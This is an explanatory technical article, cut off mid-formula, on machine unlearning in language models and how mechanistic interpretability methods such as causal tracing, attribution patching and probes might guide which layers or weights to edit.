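# Using mechanistic interpretability to choose which parameters to edit when unlearning knowledge in language models

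## What does unlearning change in a language model?

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. People may want this because a language model has memorised private details that someone has a legal right to have deleted, passages of a copyrighted novel, or biology that would help someone build a weapon. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal outcome as a model that behaves as if the unwanted examples had never been in its training data. Retraining without those examples achieves this by definition, but few developers can afford to retrain a large model each time somebody asks for a deletion. Most methods therefore train the finished model a little further, on an objective designed to remove the unwanted knowledge.

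The further training used for unlearning changes the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers on which every answer depends. An engineer can freeze some of them and let only the rest change. If the unwanted knowledge sat in a known part of the model, freezing the other parts might protect everything else the model has learned. Whether it does is hard to establish, and depends on what the parts are and how they work together.

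### The parts that can change

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, often 32 in a model with seven or eight billion parameters. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

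Each layer contributes to the residual stream in two ways. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and copies information across in proportion. Its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, follow a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues and write the MLP's output as a weighted sum:

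MLP(x) = f(x W₁) W₂ = c₁(x) v₁ + c₂(x) v₂ + … + cₙ(x) vₙ

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP. The vectors v₁ to vₙ, called value vectors, are the rows of the second matrix. The coefficients c₁(x) to cₙ(x) come from the first matrix, and each sets how much of its value vector goes into the sum for that input. The equation follows from algebra and holds for any such MLP. Geva interprets the MLP as a kind of lookup table, in which certain inputs activate certain value vectors that hold the content. On that view, the fact that some person's father was a florist would be stored in a set of value vectors that the person's name activates.

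### How an objective pushes knowledge out

Whoever wants to unlearn something starts with two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples that carry the knowledge to be removed. The retain set holds examples that stand for everything worth keeping, and "stand for" is the right phrase, since nobody can list everything a model knows. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, give the standard way of combining the two, which is to minimise

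L(θ) = (average forget loss over the forget set) + λ · (average retain loss over the retain set)

where θ stands for all the parameters and λ sets the price of damage to the retain set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x), with p(y|x) the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

One family of methods lowers the probability of the target answers. The crudest, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the training loss so that the model gets worse at the forget set with every step. Adding the retain term gives gradient difference. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because log p(y|x) has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues showed that the push to lower it stays about equally strong even after the model has stopped giving the answer, and that under plain gradient ascent the model soon writes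 gibberish on every subject, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts a brake on the push. With p₀ for the probability under the original model, the NPO forget loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

which can never fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). At the start p equals p₀ and the weight is 1. With β = 1, the weight is down to about 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. As β approaches zero the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

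Fan and colleagues objected to the yardstick p₀. Models memorise some examples strongly and others barely, and NPO asks for a drop relative to the starting point in every case, so it spends effort on examples that were nearly forgotten to begin with and too little on the stubborn ones. Their variant, SimNPO, does without the original model. As *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) writes it out, the loss is

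−(2/β) · log σ(−β·a − γ)

where a is the average log-probability per token of the answer, γ is a margin and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Averaging per token keeps long answers from counting differently merely because they are long. SimNPO remains a common point of comparison in 2026.

The other family of methods directly changes the vectors in the residual stream, which in turn changes the answer probabilities. Its forget loss pushes the model's representation of forget-set text towards an uninformative target, and its retain loss keeps the representation of retain-set text close to its original value. The best-known method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which uses a fixed random vector as the target.

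### The mask

Whatever the loss, training proceeds in small steps. At each step an algorithm computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives for every parameter the direction in which the loss rises, and moves the parameters a little the other way. A mask m adds one restriction:

θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L(θ))

The step size is η, and m holds one entry for each parameter, 1 for "free to change" and 0 for "frozen". The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If m contains only ones, the result is a global update. If m has ones for every weight in layers 5 to 7 and zeros elsewhere, the result is what papers describe as editing three layers. The ones can also pick out particular value vectors, or a scatter of single weights all over the network. "Which layers?" and "which weights?" are therefore the same question at different resolutions. (One practical wrinkle: common optimisers such as AdamW also shrink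 every weight slightly at each step, so the mask has to cover the whole update and not just the gradient, or the frozen weights will drift.)

Lee and colleagues report that most work on localised unlearning argues for using a small mask to restrict updates to a critical subset of weights, because unrestricted updates erode general knowledge. But freezing 99% of the weights does not necessarily protect 99% of that knowledge.

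The weighted sum above shows why freezing most of the weights does not by itself protect retained inputs. Suppose the mask frees a single value vector v, and unlearning shifts it by δ. For any input x, the MLP's output then shifts by c(x)·δ. If v's coefficient is 2.0 on a question from the forget set and 1.5 on a harmless question, the output for the harmless question shifts three quarters as much, even though no other weight has changed. This shift enters the residual stream and changes the input to the frozen layers above. A retained input is protected when the freed weights contribute little to its computation, which the share of frozen weights does not measure. A very small mask could do more harm than a larger one, since a few weights may have to change a lot to produce the forgetting that many weights could produce with small changes.

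### How researchers judge the result

A successful unlearning method has to remove the target knowledge and keep the rest. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) adds that the forgetting should carry over to rephrased questions and that the procedure should take less compute than retraining. Most of the numerical results come from two benchmarks.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, then trained models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the forget set) while keeping its knowledge of the others. Because the authors are fictional, the model's other training data cannot contain facts about them, and training a comparison model without the forget set takes little compute.

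That comparison model allows a strict test. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one. The paraphrase matters because a model can stop reproducing the exact sentence from its training and still give "historical fiction" a higher probability than "romance" when asked what an author writes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the model never trained on the authors. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means the test cannot distinguish the two models.

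TOFU tests retention with questions at three distances from the target: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. In one run with gradient difference on Llama-2-7B, performance on the other invented authors fell steeply along with the forget set, performance on real authors fell less, and performance on world facts hardly changed. Maini and colleagues tried four methods in early 2024, and all failed by the team's own standard, either because the test still detected the difference or because the model became useless. Within months, NPO achieved reasonable results even with half of the data in the forget set, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed of the field. A remaining limitation for questions about location is that TOFU's facts enter the model in a short burst of extra training and may not end up where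 a fact from pretraining would.

The second benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), tests for knowledge that models picked up in pretraining. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (4,157 in one edition of the paper, though the count differs between editions). They asked about precursors and neighbours of hazardous knowledge to avoid publishing anything dangerous. The forget set contains papers and documents on the same topics but not the questions themselves, so a method has to remove knowledge of a whole area using only samples of it. The goal is an accuracy near 25%, the same as guessing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows the set-up researchers still use, with ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on academic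 subjects, as the check on general knowledge.

An average MMLU score can hide losses in subjects close to the unlearning target. The method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its MMLU scores in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the target, dropped heavily.

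In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) tested a harsher version of the same problem. They taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their majors. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%. Their own method, which trains the model's final representations to be statistically independent of the tokens to be forgotten, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. The evidence comes from one small model, and the comparison was made by the inventors of the better-performing method. Still, it shows that unlearning can preserve closely related facts, and that the choice of objective can matter a great deal even when no weights are frozen.

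All these tests measure answers, but a model may retain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. In a relearning test, the tester checks for this by briefly training the unlearned model and then asking the old questions again. Training on the forgotten facts would teach them to any model, so a fair test of that kind needs a comparison with a model not previously trained on them. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by training on other people's personal details. They then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once. Some email addresses came back even after unlearning with SimNPO, which had done best of the published methods on direct questions.

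Relearning also distorts the metrics used to evaluate unlearning. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested several metrics under four kinds of attack and found that relearning distorted them most. The most robust metric was extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the tester must supply before the model completes it. If the tester must supply the first three of ten tokens, the score is 0.7.

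Longer or more aggressive training usually increases forgetting and reduces retention, so each method has a trade-off curve showing the best retention it reaches at each level of forgetting. A single reported point per method may only reflect when the researchers stopped training. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent removed more knowledge but NPO retained more, so neither was clearly better. When they blended each unlearned model's weights with the original weights until retention matched, NPO removed more.

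Lee and colleagues handle the problem by measuring forgetting when utility has fallen to 95% of its starting value, and by computing the area under the whole curve. Shkabrii and colleagues compared full curves across eight benchmarks, which took about 2,400 training settings and roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs.

A single pair of forgetting and retention scores is especially misleading when a mask limits which weights can change. With the same step size and number of steps, a model with most of its weights frozen tends to forget less and therefore retain more. Someone who looks only at the retention score will conclude that the mask protected knowledge, when it only slowed unlearning.

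### Why look inside the model

Trial and error is a poor way to find a good mask. A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion subsets of layers, without counting subsets of individual weights, and judging each candidate properly requires a separate trade-off curve. Mechanistic interpretability may offer a shortcut. It is the study of how the internal parts of a network produce its output, including which heads and MLPs help answer a question, what information their vectors carry, and how the answer changes when a researcher interferes with one of them. A procedure that uses this evidence to assign a piece of knowledge to particular layers, components or weights is a form of localisation. Its result can be written directly as a mask, with ones at the location and zeros elsewhere.

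Such a mask might also make forgetting last. Lee and colleagues cite a finding by Yihuai Hong and colleagues that current methods change how a model retrieves a fact without really altering the value vectors that store it. If so, that would help explain why brief retraining can bring the fact back, and editing the value vectors directly might make the forgetting last longer.

The case for localized unlearning rests on several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A researcher may locate a fact correctly and gain nothing by editing there, because the same weights are also used for many other facts. An edit in the right place may achieve an excellent trade-off between forgetting and retained performance, yet the model may still recover the knowledge in a relearning test. Even if a localized edit works better than updating all the weights, the location may not be the reason, since freezing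 90% of the weights might help regardless of which 10% are left to train. To rule that out, an experiment needs a random-mask control, which runs the same unlearning on an equally large set of randomly chosen parameters.

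## How are the layers to edit usually chosen?

Researchers usually choose the layers to edit by trying several and keeping the one that scores best, or by copying the choice from an earlier paper. One widely copied choice comes from RMU, an unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark. By default, RMU scrambles the residual stream at layer 7 and changes weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7. That setting suited the hazardous-knowledge tasks it was designed for, and later studies have applied it to quite different models and topics.

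### How RMU works

RMU acts on activations, which here are the residual stream vectors after a chosen layer ℓ. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that lengthening these vectors on hazardous text, at a fairly early layer, leaves the later layers unable to process them.

Training starts with a frozen copy of the original model and a random vector u. The entries of u are random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled so that the whole vector has length 1, and u stays the same throughout training. For each token t in the forget set, the forget loss measures the squared distance between the current activation h(t) and a target, c·u:

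L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

The number c is the steering strength, and it sets the length of the target vector. For each token in the retain set, a second loss measures how far the activation has moved from h₀(t), its value in the frozen copy:

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

RMU minimises L_forget + α · L_retain, where α is the retain weight. It updates only the MLP weights of layer ℓ and the two layers before it. To remove two subjects at once, Li and colleagues alternated single steps on biosecurity text and cybersecurity text.

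Shkabrii and colleagues show what the forget loss asks for by splitting it in two. With h̄ for the average activation over the forget-set tokens,

L_forget = ‖h̄ − c·u‖² + average of ‖h(t) − h̄‖²

The first part moves the average activation to the target, and the second pulls the activations together. If the loss reached zero, every forget-set token would have the same activation at layer ℓ. The later layers would then receive the same vector for a question about a father's job as for one about a mother's job, so the model would have to give both the same answer.

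RMU also worked on models larger than Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues applied it to Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, where it lowered WMDP biosecurity scores from about 75% to 31% and 34%, respectively, and MMLU scores by one or two points.

### Where layers 5 to 7 came from

Li and colleagues chose layers by trial and error for CUT, an earlier version of the method that pushed activations along a direction derived from topic keywords instead of a random one. They tried every layer from the third to the last as ℓ, and also varied the number of training batches from 10 to 1,000 and the retain weight from 1 to 10,000. Computing the loss at one layer and updating three was enough in practice and saved memory. They used a general idea from interpretability to choose which components to edit, updating only MLPs because, in their view, MLPs encode the model's knowledge.

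The same search showed that a setting can transfer badly from one model to another. The final retain weight was 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, a roughly 700-fold difference on the same task.

A search can also only select for what its scores measure. Li and colleagues compared settings by their WMDP and MMLU accuracy, neither of which measures whether further training can restore the knowledge. When they applied CUT to Mistral-7B and then trained the model further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered. They suggested that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it because it changes only three layers. A search that included a relearning test might have picked different layers, or more of them.

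The setting nevertheless became a standard. OpenUnlearning, a widely used framework for running and comparing unlearning methods, uses layer 7 by default for RMU. Shkabrii and colleagues used layer 7 on all their benchmarks, across five models with one to seven billion parameters. The material to forget included fictitious authors, BBC news articles, four Harry Potter books and random noise planted in the training data. For the news articles and the books, as for WMDP, they also updated only layers 5 to 7. Even on WMDP the task differed somewhat, because their retain set consisted of general biology papers and computer-science text from GitHub, while Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles.

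This was a reasonable way to compare seven methods, and RMU's steering strength and learning rate were tuned on every benchmark. But the relative depth of layer 7 depends on how many layers a model has. It is about a quarter of the way up Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, and about halfway up Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16.

On TOFU, Shkabrii and colleagues therefore also tried other depths, steering activations at layers 6, 11 and 15 of Llama-3.2-1B and each time updating that layer and the two before it. They pooled these runs with the others into one trade-off curve, so the results don't show which depth did best. In their test with occupations and majors, RMU still did poorly after they tuned the choice of layer. An objective that gives all forget-set tokens the same activation may destroy closely related facts at any depth, in which case choosing a better layer would not help.

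### A search on another model

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, studied the effects of applying several modifications to one model, such as unlearning followed by compression. To use RMU on Llama-3 8B, they ran a new search instead of reusing layer 7. The search covered five retain weights and five lengths of training. Their table of settings lists only 3 and 17 for the layer, which could mean all fifteen layers in that range or just those two, so the full grid had either 375 combinations or 50.

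The search selected layer 3, with a retain weight of 1,000 and 250 batches of training. Most of the other combinations either had no effect on the model or badly harmed its general ability. Good settings for RMU seem to be rare, so a researcher who tries only a handful of settings on a new layer will probably see unlearning fail, even if the layer is a good choice.

The result does not establish that layer 3 is the best layer to edit in Llama-3 8B, because it is at the edge of the range they searched and an even earlier layer might have done better. They also left the steering strength at the default value in RMU's published code, which matters a great deal when comparing layers.

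Kolbeinsson and colleagues trained only the last 16 layers for two other unlearning methods in the same study, gradient ascent and gradient difference, because their GPUs did not have enough memory to train more. They removed the same hazardous knowledge by editing near the bottom of the model with one method and in the top half with these two, and they did not base either choice on evidence about where the knowledge was.

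### Why a fixed steering strength fails at later layers

RMU tends to work less well in the middle and later layers of a model. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the constant c, which sets the length of the target vector. They found that the forget loss fails to converge when the forget-set activations are already longer than c.

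Activations usually get longer with depth, because every layer adds something to the residual stream. Suppose the target length c is 20. At an early layer, a typical activation might have length 5, so RMU has to make it four times as long, which is the kind of disruption Li and colleagues wanted. At a late layer, the typical length might be 100, so RMU has to shrink the activation to a fifth of its length. RMU can change only three MLPs, and they would have to cancel most of what the layers below them added to the residual stream. That is probably much harder than adding a large vector.

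Later layers also seem to be harder to disturb. Dang and colleagues measured this by adding a fixed noise vector ξ to the average forget-set activation h̄ at one layer and observing the output g of the layers above it. They define noise sensitivity as

‖g(h̄ + ξ) − g(h̄)‖² / ‖g(h̄)‖²

which is the squared change in the output relative to the output's own squared length. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sensitivity fell with depth. Part of the fall may simply reflect longer activations, which make the same noise relatively smaller. In either case a deep layer needs stronger steering to produce the same confusion, and a fixed c gives it steering that is weaker in proportion.

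Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the activation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes the new target as

β · ‖h₀(x)‖ · u

where ‖h₀(x)‖ is the length of the forget-set activation in the original model and β is a constant. With β = 4, the target in the example above would have length 20 at the early layer, as before, and 400 at the late one. Dang and colleagues report that Adaptive RMU works at most layers and takes no extra computation. The claim comes from the people who invented the variant, but the scaling problem that it addresses follows fairly directly from the form of the loss.

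A layer may therefore do badly in a search only because c is poorly scaled for it. Kolbeinsson and colleagues held c fixed in their search and selected the earliest layer they considered. A fixed c could produce that result even if the hazardous knowledge were just as easy to remove at later layers. The retain weight α causes a similar distortion. If activations are ten times longer at one layer than at another, a 1% change in them adds a hundred times as much to L_retain, so the same α protects harmless text far more strongly at that layer. A fair comparison between layers requires tuning both c and α at each one.

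If RMU does work at most layers once its strength is set properly, its success at a given layer is also poor evidence that the knowledge is stored there. Every question passes through all the layers, so scrambling the activations at any one of them can block the answer, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

### What a full search would cost

Tuning each layer separately takes many runs. A model with 32 layers has 30 windows of three consecutive layers. Testing every combination of five steering strengths, four retain weights and three learning rates takes 60 runs per window, or 1,800 in total.

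Shkabrii and colleagues report that one RMU run on Zephyr-7B, with cybersecurity as the target, took about 12 minutes to train and 11 minutes to evaluate on two A100 GPUs. At that rate, 1,800 runs would occupy both GPUs for about 690 hours, or nearly a month, to choose a window for one model and one topic. That is three quarters of the number of runs in their entire comparison of seven methods. The actual time would be longer, because RMU stops computing at layer ℓ, so every training step takes longer at a deeper window. A relearning test after each run would add more time.

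The three layers also don't have to be consecutive. There are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32. With the same 60 runs for each choice, the search would take about 13 years on the two GPUs.

Researchers limit the search over layers and steering strengths. Shkabrii and colleagues mostly fixed the layer and tuned the steering strength, while Kolbeinsson and colleagues fixed the steering strength and searched over layers. Both shortcuts can miss a good combination. A score that ranked the layers before any unlearning would save most of this work, if the ranking was right.

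### What a better guide would have to show

A method that uses interpretability to choose layers should identify the good ones before anyone runs a search. Researchers could test this by publishing a ranking of the 30 windows, then tuning each window separately and comparing the resulting trade-off curves with the ranking. Publishing the ranking first matters because, once a search has picked a layer, it is easy to find a reason why the knowledge should have been there. One correct prediction would be weak evidence, since a window picked at random has a one in ten chance of being among the best three.

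The guide would also have to outperform simpler alternatives, such as the default of layers 5 to 7 and windows chosen at random. The comparison should use the same loss and the same number of tuning runs for each method. Otherwise, a new mask tuned 60 times may outperform a default tuned once just because it had more tuning.

In an early comparison, Li and colleagues tested RMU against several methods, including Selective Synaptic Dampening, which finds the parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them. Selective Synaptic Dampening left Zephyr-7B with a biosecurity score of 50.2% and cut its MMLU average from 58.1% to 40.7%. RMU did far better on both measures, but the result can't show whether the choice of parameters was responsible, because the methods also change the weights differently. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which was designed for image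 classifiers, shrinks the weights it selects, while RMU trains its selected weights towards a target.

Finally, the guide has to work on new models and topics. Researchers could develop it on Zephyr-7B with biosecurity as the target, then apply it unchanged to Llama-3 8B with a set of news articles as the target, without a new search to calibrate it. If it still picks good layers, developers could use it on models where 1,800 runs would be impractical.

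## How does interpretability locate a piece of knowledge?

Ranking layers before any unlearning requires a way to locate a piece of knowledge. Suppose a model completes "Fact: Joe Montana plays the sport of" with "football", and its developer wants to remove that fact. The fact's location can mean where a researcher can read "football" from the model's activations, where interfering with the computation changes the answer, or which weights store the link between Montana and football.

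The layers where a fact can be read or disrupted can differ from the layer whose weights supply it. For example, if an MLP in layer 4 adds "football" to the residual stream whenever the model reads Joe Montana's name, the sport can be read from the stream from layer 4 onward. Scrambling the stream at any of those layers could change the answer, but only layer 4 contains the weights that supplied the fact. Most interpretability methods examine activations, while an unlearning mask selects weights, so using these methods to choose a mask also requires inferring which weights supplied the fact.

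### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. It compares three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation. Say the probability of "football" is 0.90.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Joe Montana" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell whom the sentence is about, and the probability drops to 0.10.
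3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The later layers compute from there, and the probability rises to 0.55.

The total effect of the noise is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The indirect effect of the restored activation is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, a little over half of the total. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a map of indirect effects across the model. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so restoring the residual stream one layer higher might also recover 0.45. The indirect effects therefore don't add up to the total effect.

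Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Montana" in the example), recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect peaked again in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

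The score at layer 15 reflects everything the lower layers have added, so Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last token of the name, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They then restored the residual stream while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring it at the lowest layers no longer helped, so the information there seems to need processing by the middle MLPs before it affects the answer. Restoring it at those layers still helped when they kept the attention outputs corrupted instead.

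These tests are good evidence that the middle MLPs help recall facts, but they don't show that the model depends on any one of them. Restoring an activation shows that it is enough to partly recover the answer when the rest of the information about the subject is noise. The model may have other routes to the same answer, and Hochman and colleagues have since found such redundant routes in factual recall.

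Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the technique has many subtleties in its use and interpretation. For example, a researcher can choose to replace Montana's name with a baseball player's instead of adding noise, or to measure the model's raw score for "football" instead of its probability. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that such choices can change which components look important.

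The method is also slow, because each location tested takes a separate pass through the model. Restoring the residual stream at each layer and token position, one at a time, takes 480 passes for a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model. Llama-3 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so testing them one by one would take as many passes for a single fact at a single token. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of components and can be prohibitive for the largest models.

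### A faster estimate

Attribution patching estimates the result of each restoration without running it. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a linear approximation to activation patching:

estimated effect of restoring h ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂M/∂h

Here h is an activation and M is the measure of success, such as the probability of "football". The gradient ∂M/∂h, computed on the corrupted run, is the rate at which M changes with h. Multiplying it by the change in h from the corrupted to the clean value estimates the resulting change in M. One backward pass computes the gradients for all activations. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used two forward passes and one backward pass to score every connection between components.

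The formula is accurate only if M changes along a straight line, so it fails when the corrupted run is on a flat part of a curve. Suppose the probability of "football" is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, and one component moves z from −6 in the corrupted run to 6 in the clean run. The slope at −6 is about 0.0025, so the formula gives an effect of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, while the true effect is 0.995. Attention weights can have the same problem because they also come from a function that flattens at its extremes.

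Attribution patching can also miss a component whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the answer's score by 0.50 directly and lowers it by 0.40 through a later head, its true effect is 0.10, but overestimating the negative part by a quarter would reduce the estimate to zero. Kramár and colleagues found two classes of failure in attribution patching that produce false negatives. They recommend using it to select components, then testing those components with real activation patching. They also offer a corrected version and a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

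When choosing a mask, a false negative is worse than a false positive because it freezes weights that may matter, whereas a second round of patching can remove a false positive.

### Reading the sport from the activations

A linear probe tests whether information is present in an activation h without interfering with the model. It is a classifier that computes a score wₖ · h + bₖ for each sport k and picks the sport with the highest score. The researcher trains one probe per layer on some athletes and tests it on others. Testing on new athletes is essential because an activation in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe could almost certainly fit even random labels for 1,500 athletes.

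Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) trained such probes on three models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. Probe accuracy tends to stay high after the sport has entered the residual stream, so they looked for the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They took those layers to be where the model looks up the sport. The method needs only one pass per athlete to save the activations, plus some quick training.

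A successful probe shows that the sport is readable, but the model may not use that information. For example, Sharma and Le found that demographic information was strongly present in early layers, but interventions affected behaviour mostly in later ones. Probes also need answers that fall into a few fixed categories, so Guo and colleagues could not use them on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of varied facts.

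The logit lens needs no training. It uses the model's final matrix to convert an activation from the middle of the model into token probabilities. The most probable tokens suggest what the activation represents.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) applied this method to the name "Joe Montana" in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. At layer 22, the top tokens for the vector at the end of the name included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Each position in these models can take in information only from earlier tokens, so this vector cannot depend on the words "plays the sport of" that follow. The model evidently collects many facts about Montana before it uses the words that specify which one is needed.

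Geva and colleagues caution that the logit lens only approximates what an activation encodes, especially in early layers. If "football" is missing from the top tokens at layer 3, the activation may still encode the sport in a form that the final matrix cannot decode.

### From the name to the answer

Geva and colleagues combined the logit lens with interventions to work out how models retrieve facts. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts it already got right.

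"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measured what share of the top 50 logit-lens tokens for each subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. At the last token of the subject's name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token reduced this share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The early MLPs therefore seem to be the main source of the facts that accumulate at the name. This stage is called fact lookup.

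Only attention can still move the answer to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject's name, a few layers at a time. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words (in the example, "plays the sport of") cut it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were lower. Apparently, the model first moves information about the question to the last token and then retrieves the matching fact from the name.

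This retrieval is called attribute extraction. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, the final answer was the top logit-lens token in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In the vector at the name, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from many candidates, not just copying the most prominent one.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied how a model looks up an athlete's sport. They took about 1,500 athletes whose sport Pythia 2.8B predicted with a probability above 50%, and isolated five MLP layers, layers 2 to 6 of 32, that turn an athlete's name into a readable representation of the sport. These five layers alone gave the right sport 86% of the time. The team tried to find out how the roughly 50,000 neurons in these layers perform the lookup but, by their own account, mostly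 failed. They could locate the lookup to within a few layers, but could not identify which neurons stored a given athlete's sport.

Lookup and extraction are also not fully separate. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. Some of the knowledge may therefore be in the attention heads that extract it, and a mask limited to early MLPs would leave those heads frozen.

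Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several independent mechanisms contribute to the same answer and that their contributions add up. Suppose some components raise the score of everything associated with Joe Montana, and others raise the score of every sport because the prompt mentions sport. "Football" scores highest because it gets both increases. In this case, no single component holds the fact that Montana plays football, and removing one of them might leave the answer unchanged.

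### Following a path through the model

Path patching separates lookup from extraction by testing the connection between two components. The researcher picks a sender, such as the MLP in layer 4, and a receiver, such as an attention head in layer 20. The receiver gets the sender's output from a corrupted run, while everything else still gets the clean output. The change in the model's preference for "football" over "baseball" measures how much the sender contributes through that receiver.

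Guo and colleagues used path patching for the CounterFact facts, where probes did not help. They first looked for heads and MLPs whose effect on the answer does not pass through other components, and classed these as the extraction mechanism. They then tested the paths from each MLP to that mechanism, and took the MLPs with the largest effect through it as the location of fact lookup.

In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 MLPs and 1,024 attention heads, testing each component's direct effect takes at least 1,056 patched runs per prompt. Testing each MLP's effect through the extraction mechanism, treated as a single group, takes 32 more. The results are more informative than a causal trace because they show how a component affects the answer as well as how much. But they depend on identifying the extraction mechanism correctly, since an MLP that works through an overlooked head would get a low score.

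Guo and colleagues call methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching "output tracing", because they score components only by their effect on the final answer. They expected these methods to favour extraction components, which many facts share, over lookup components, which are spread across more of the model. When they compared the weights after editing, edits guided by output tracing had changed the extraction components more than the lookup components. Two reasonable methods can therefore lead to different masks for the same facts, though this comparison doesn't settle which components are better to edit.

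No study published up to August 2026 appears to have carefully compared all three places for the same facts in the same model: where a fact is readable, where intervening changes the answer, and where editing works best.

### Single neurons and the weights behind them

Other methods look for individual neurons, which here means the coefficients c₁ to cₙ in the MLP sum. Choosing a neuron also selects its value vector, so the result is easy to use as a mask.

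Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that small groups of "knowledge neurons" express particular facts. They scored neurons with integrated gradients. Let P(c) be the probability of "football" when neuron i has the value c and everything else stays the same. The score is

score(i) = cᵢ · ∫₀¹ P′(t·cᵢ) dt

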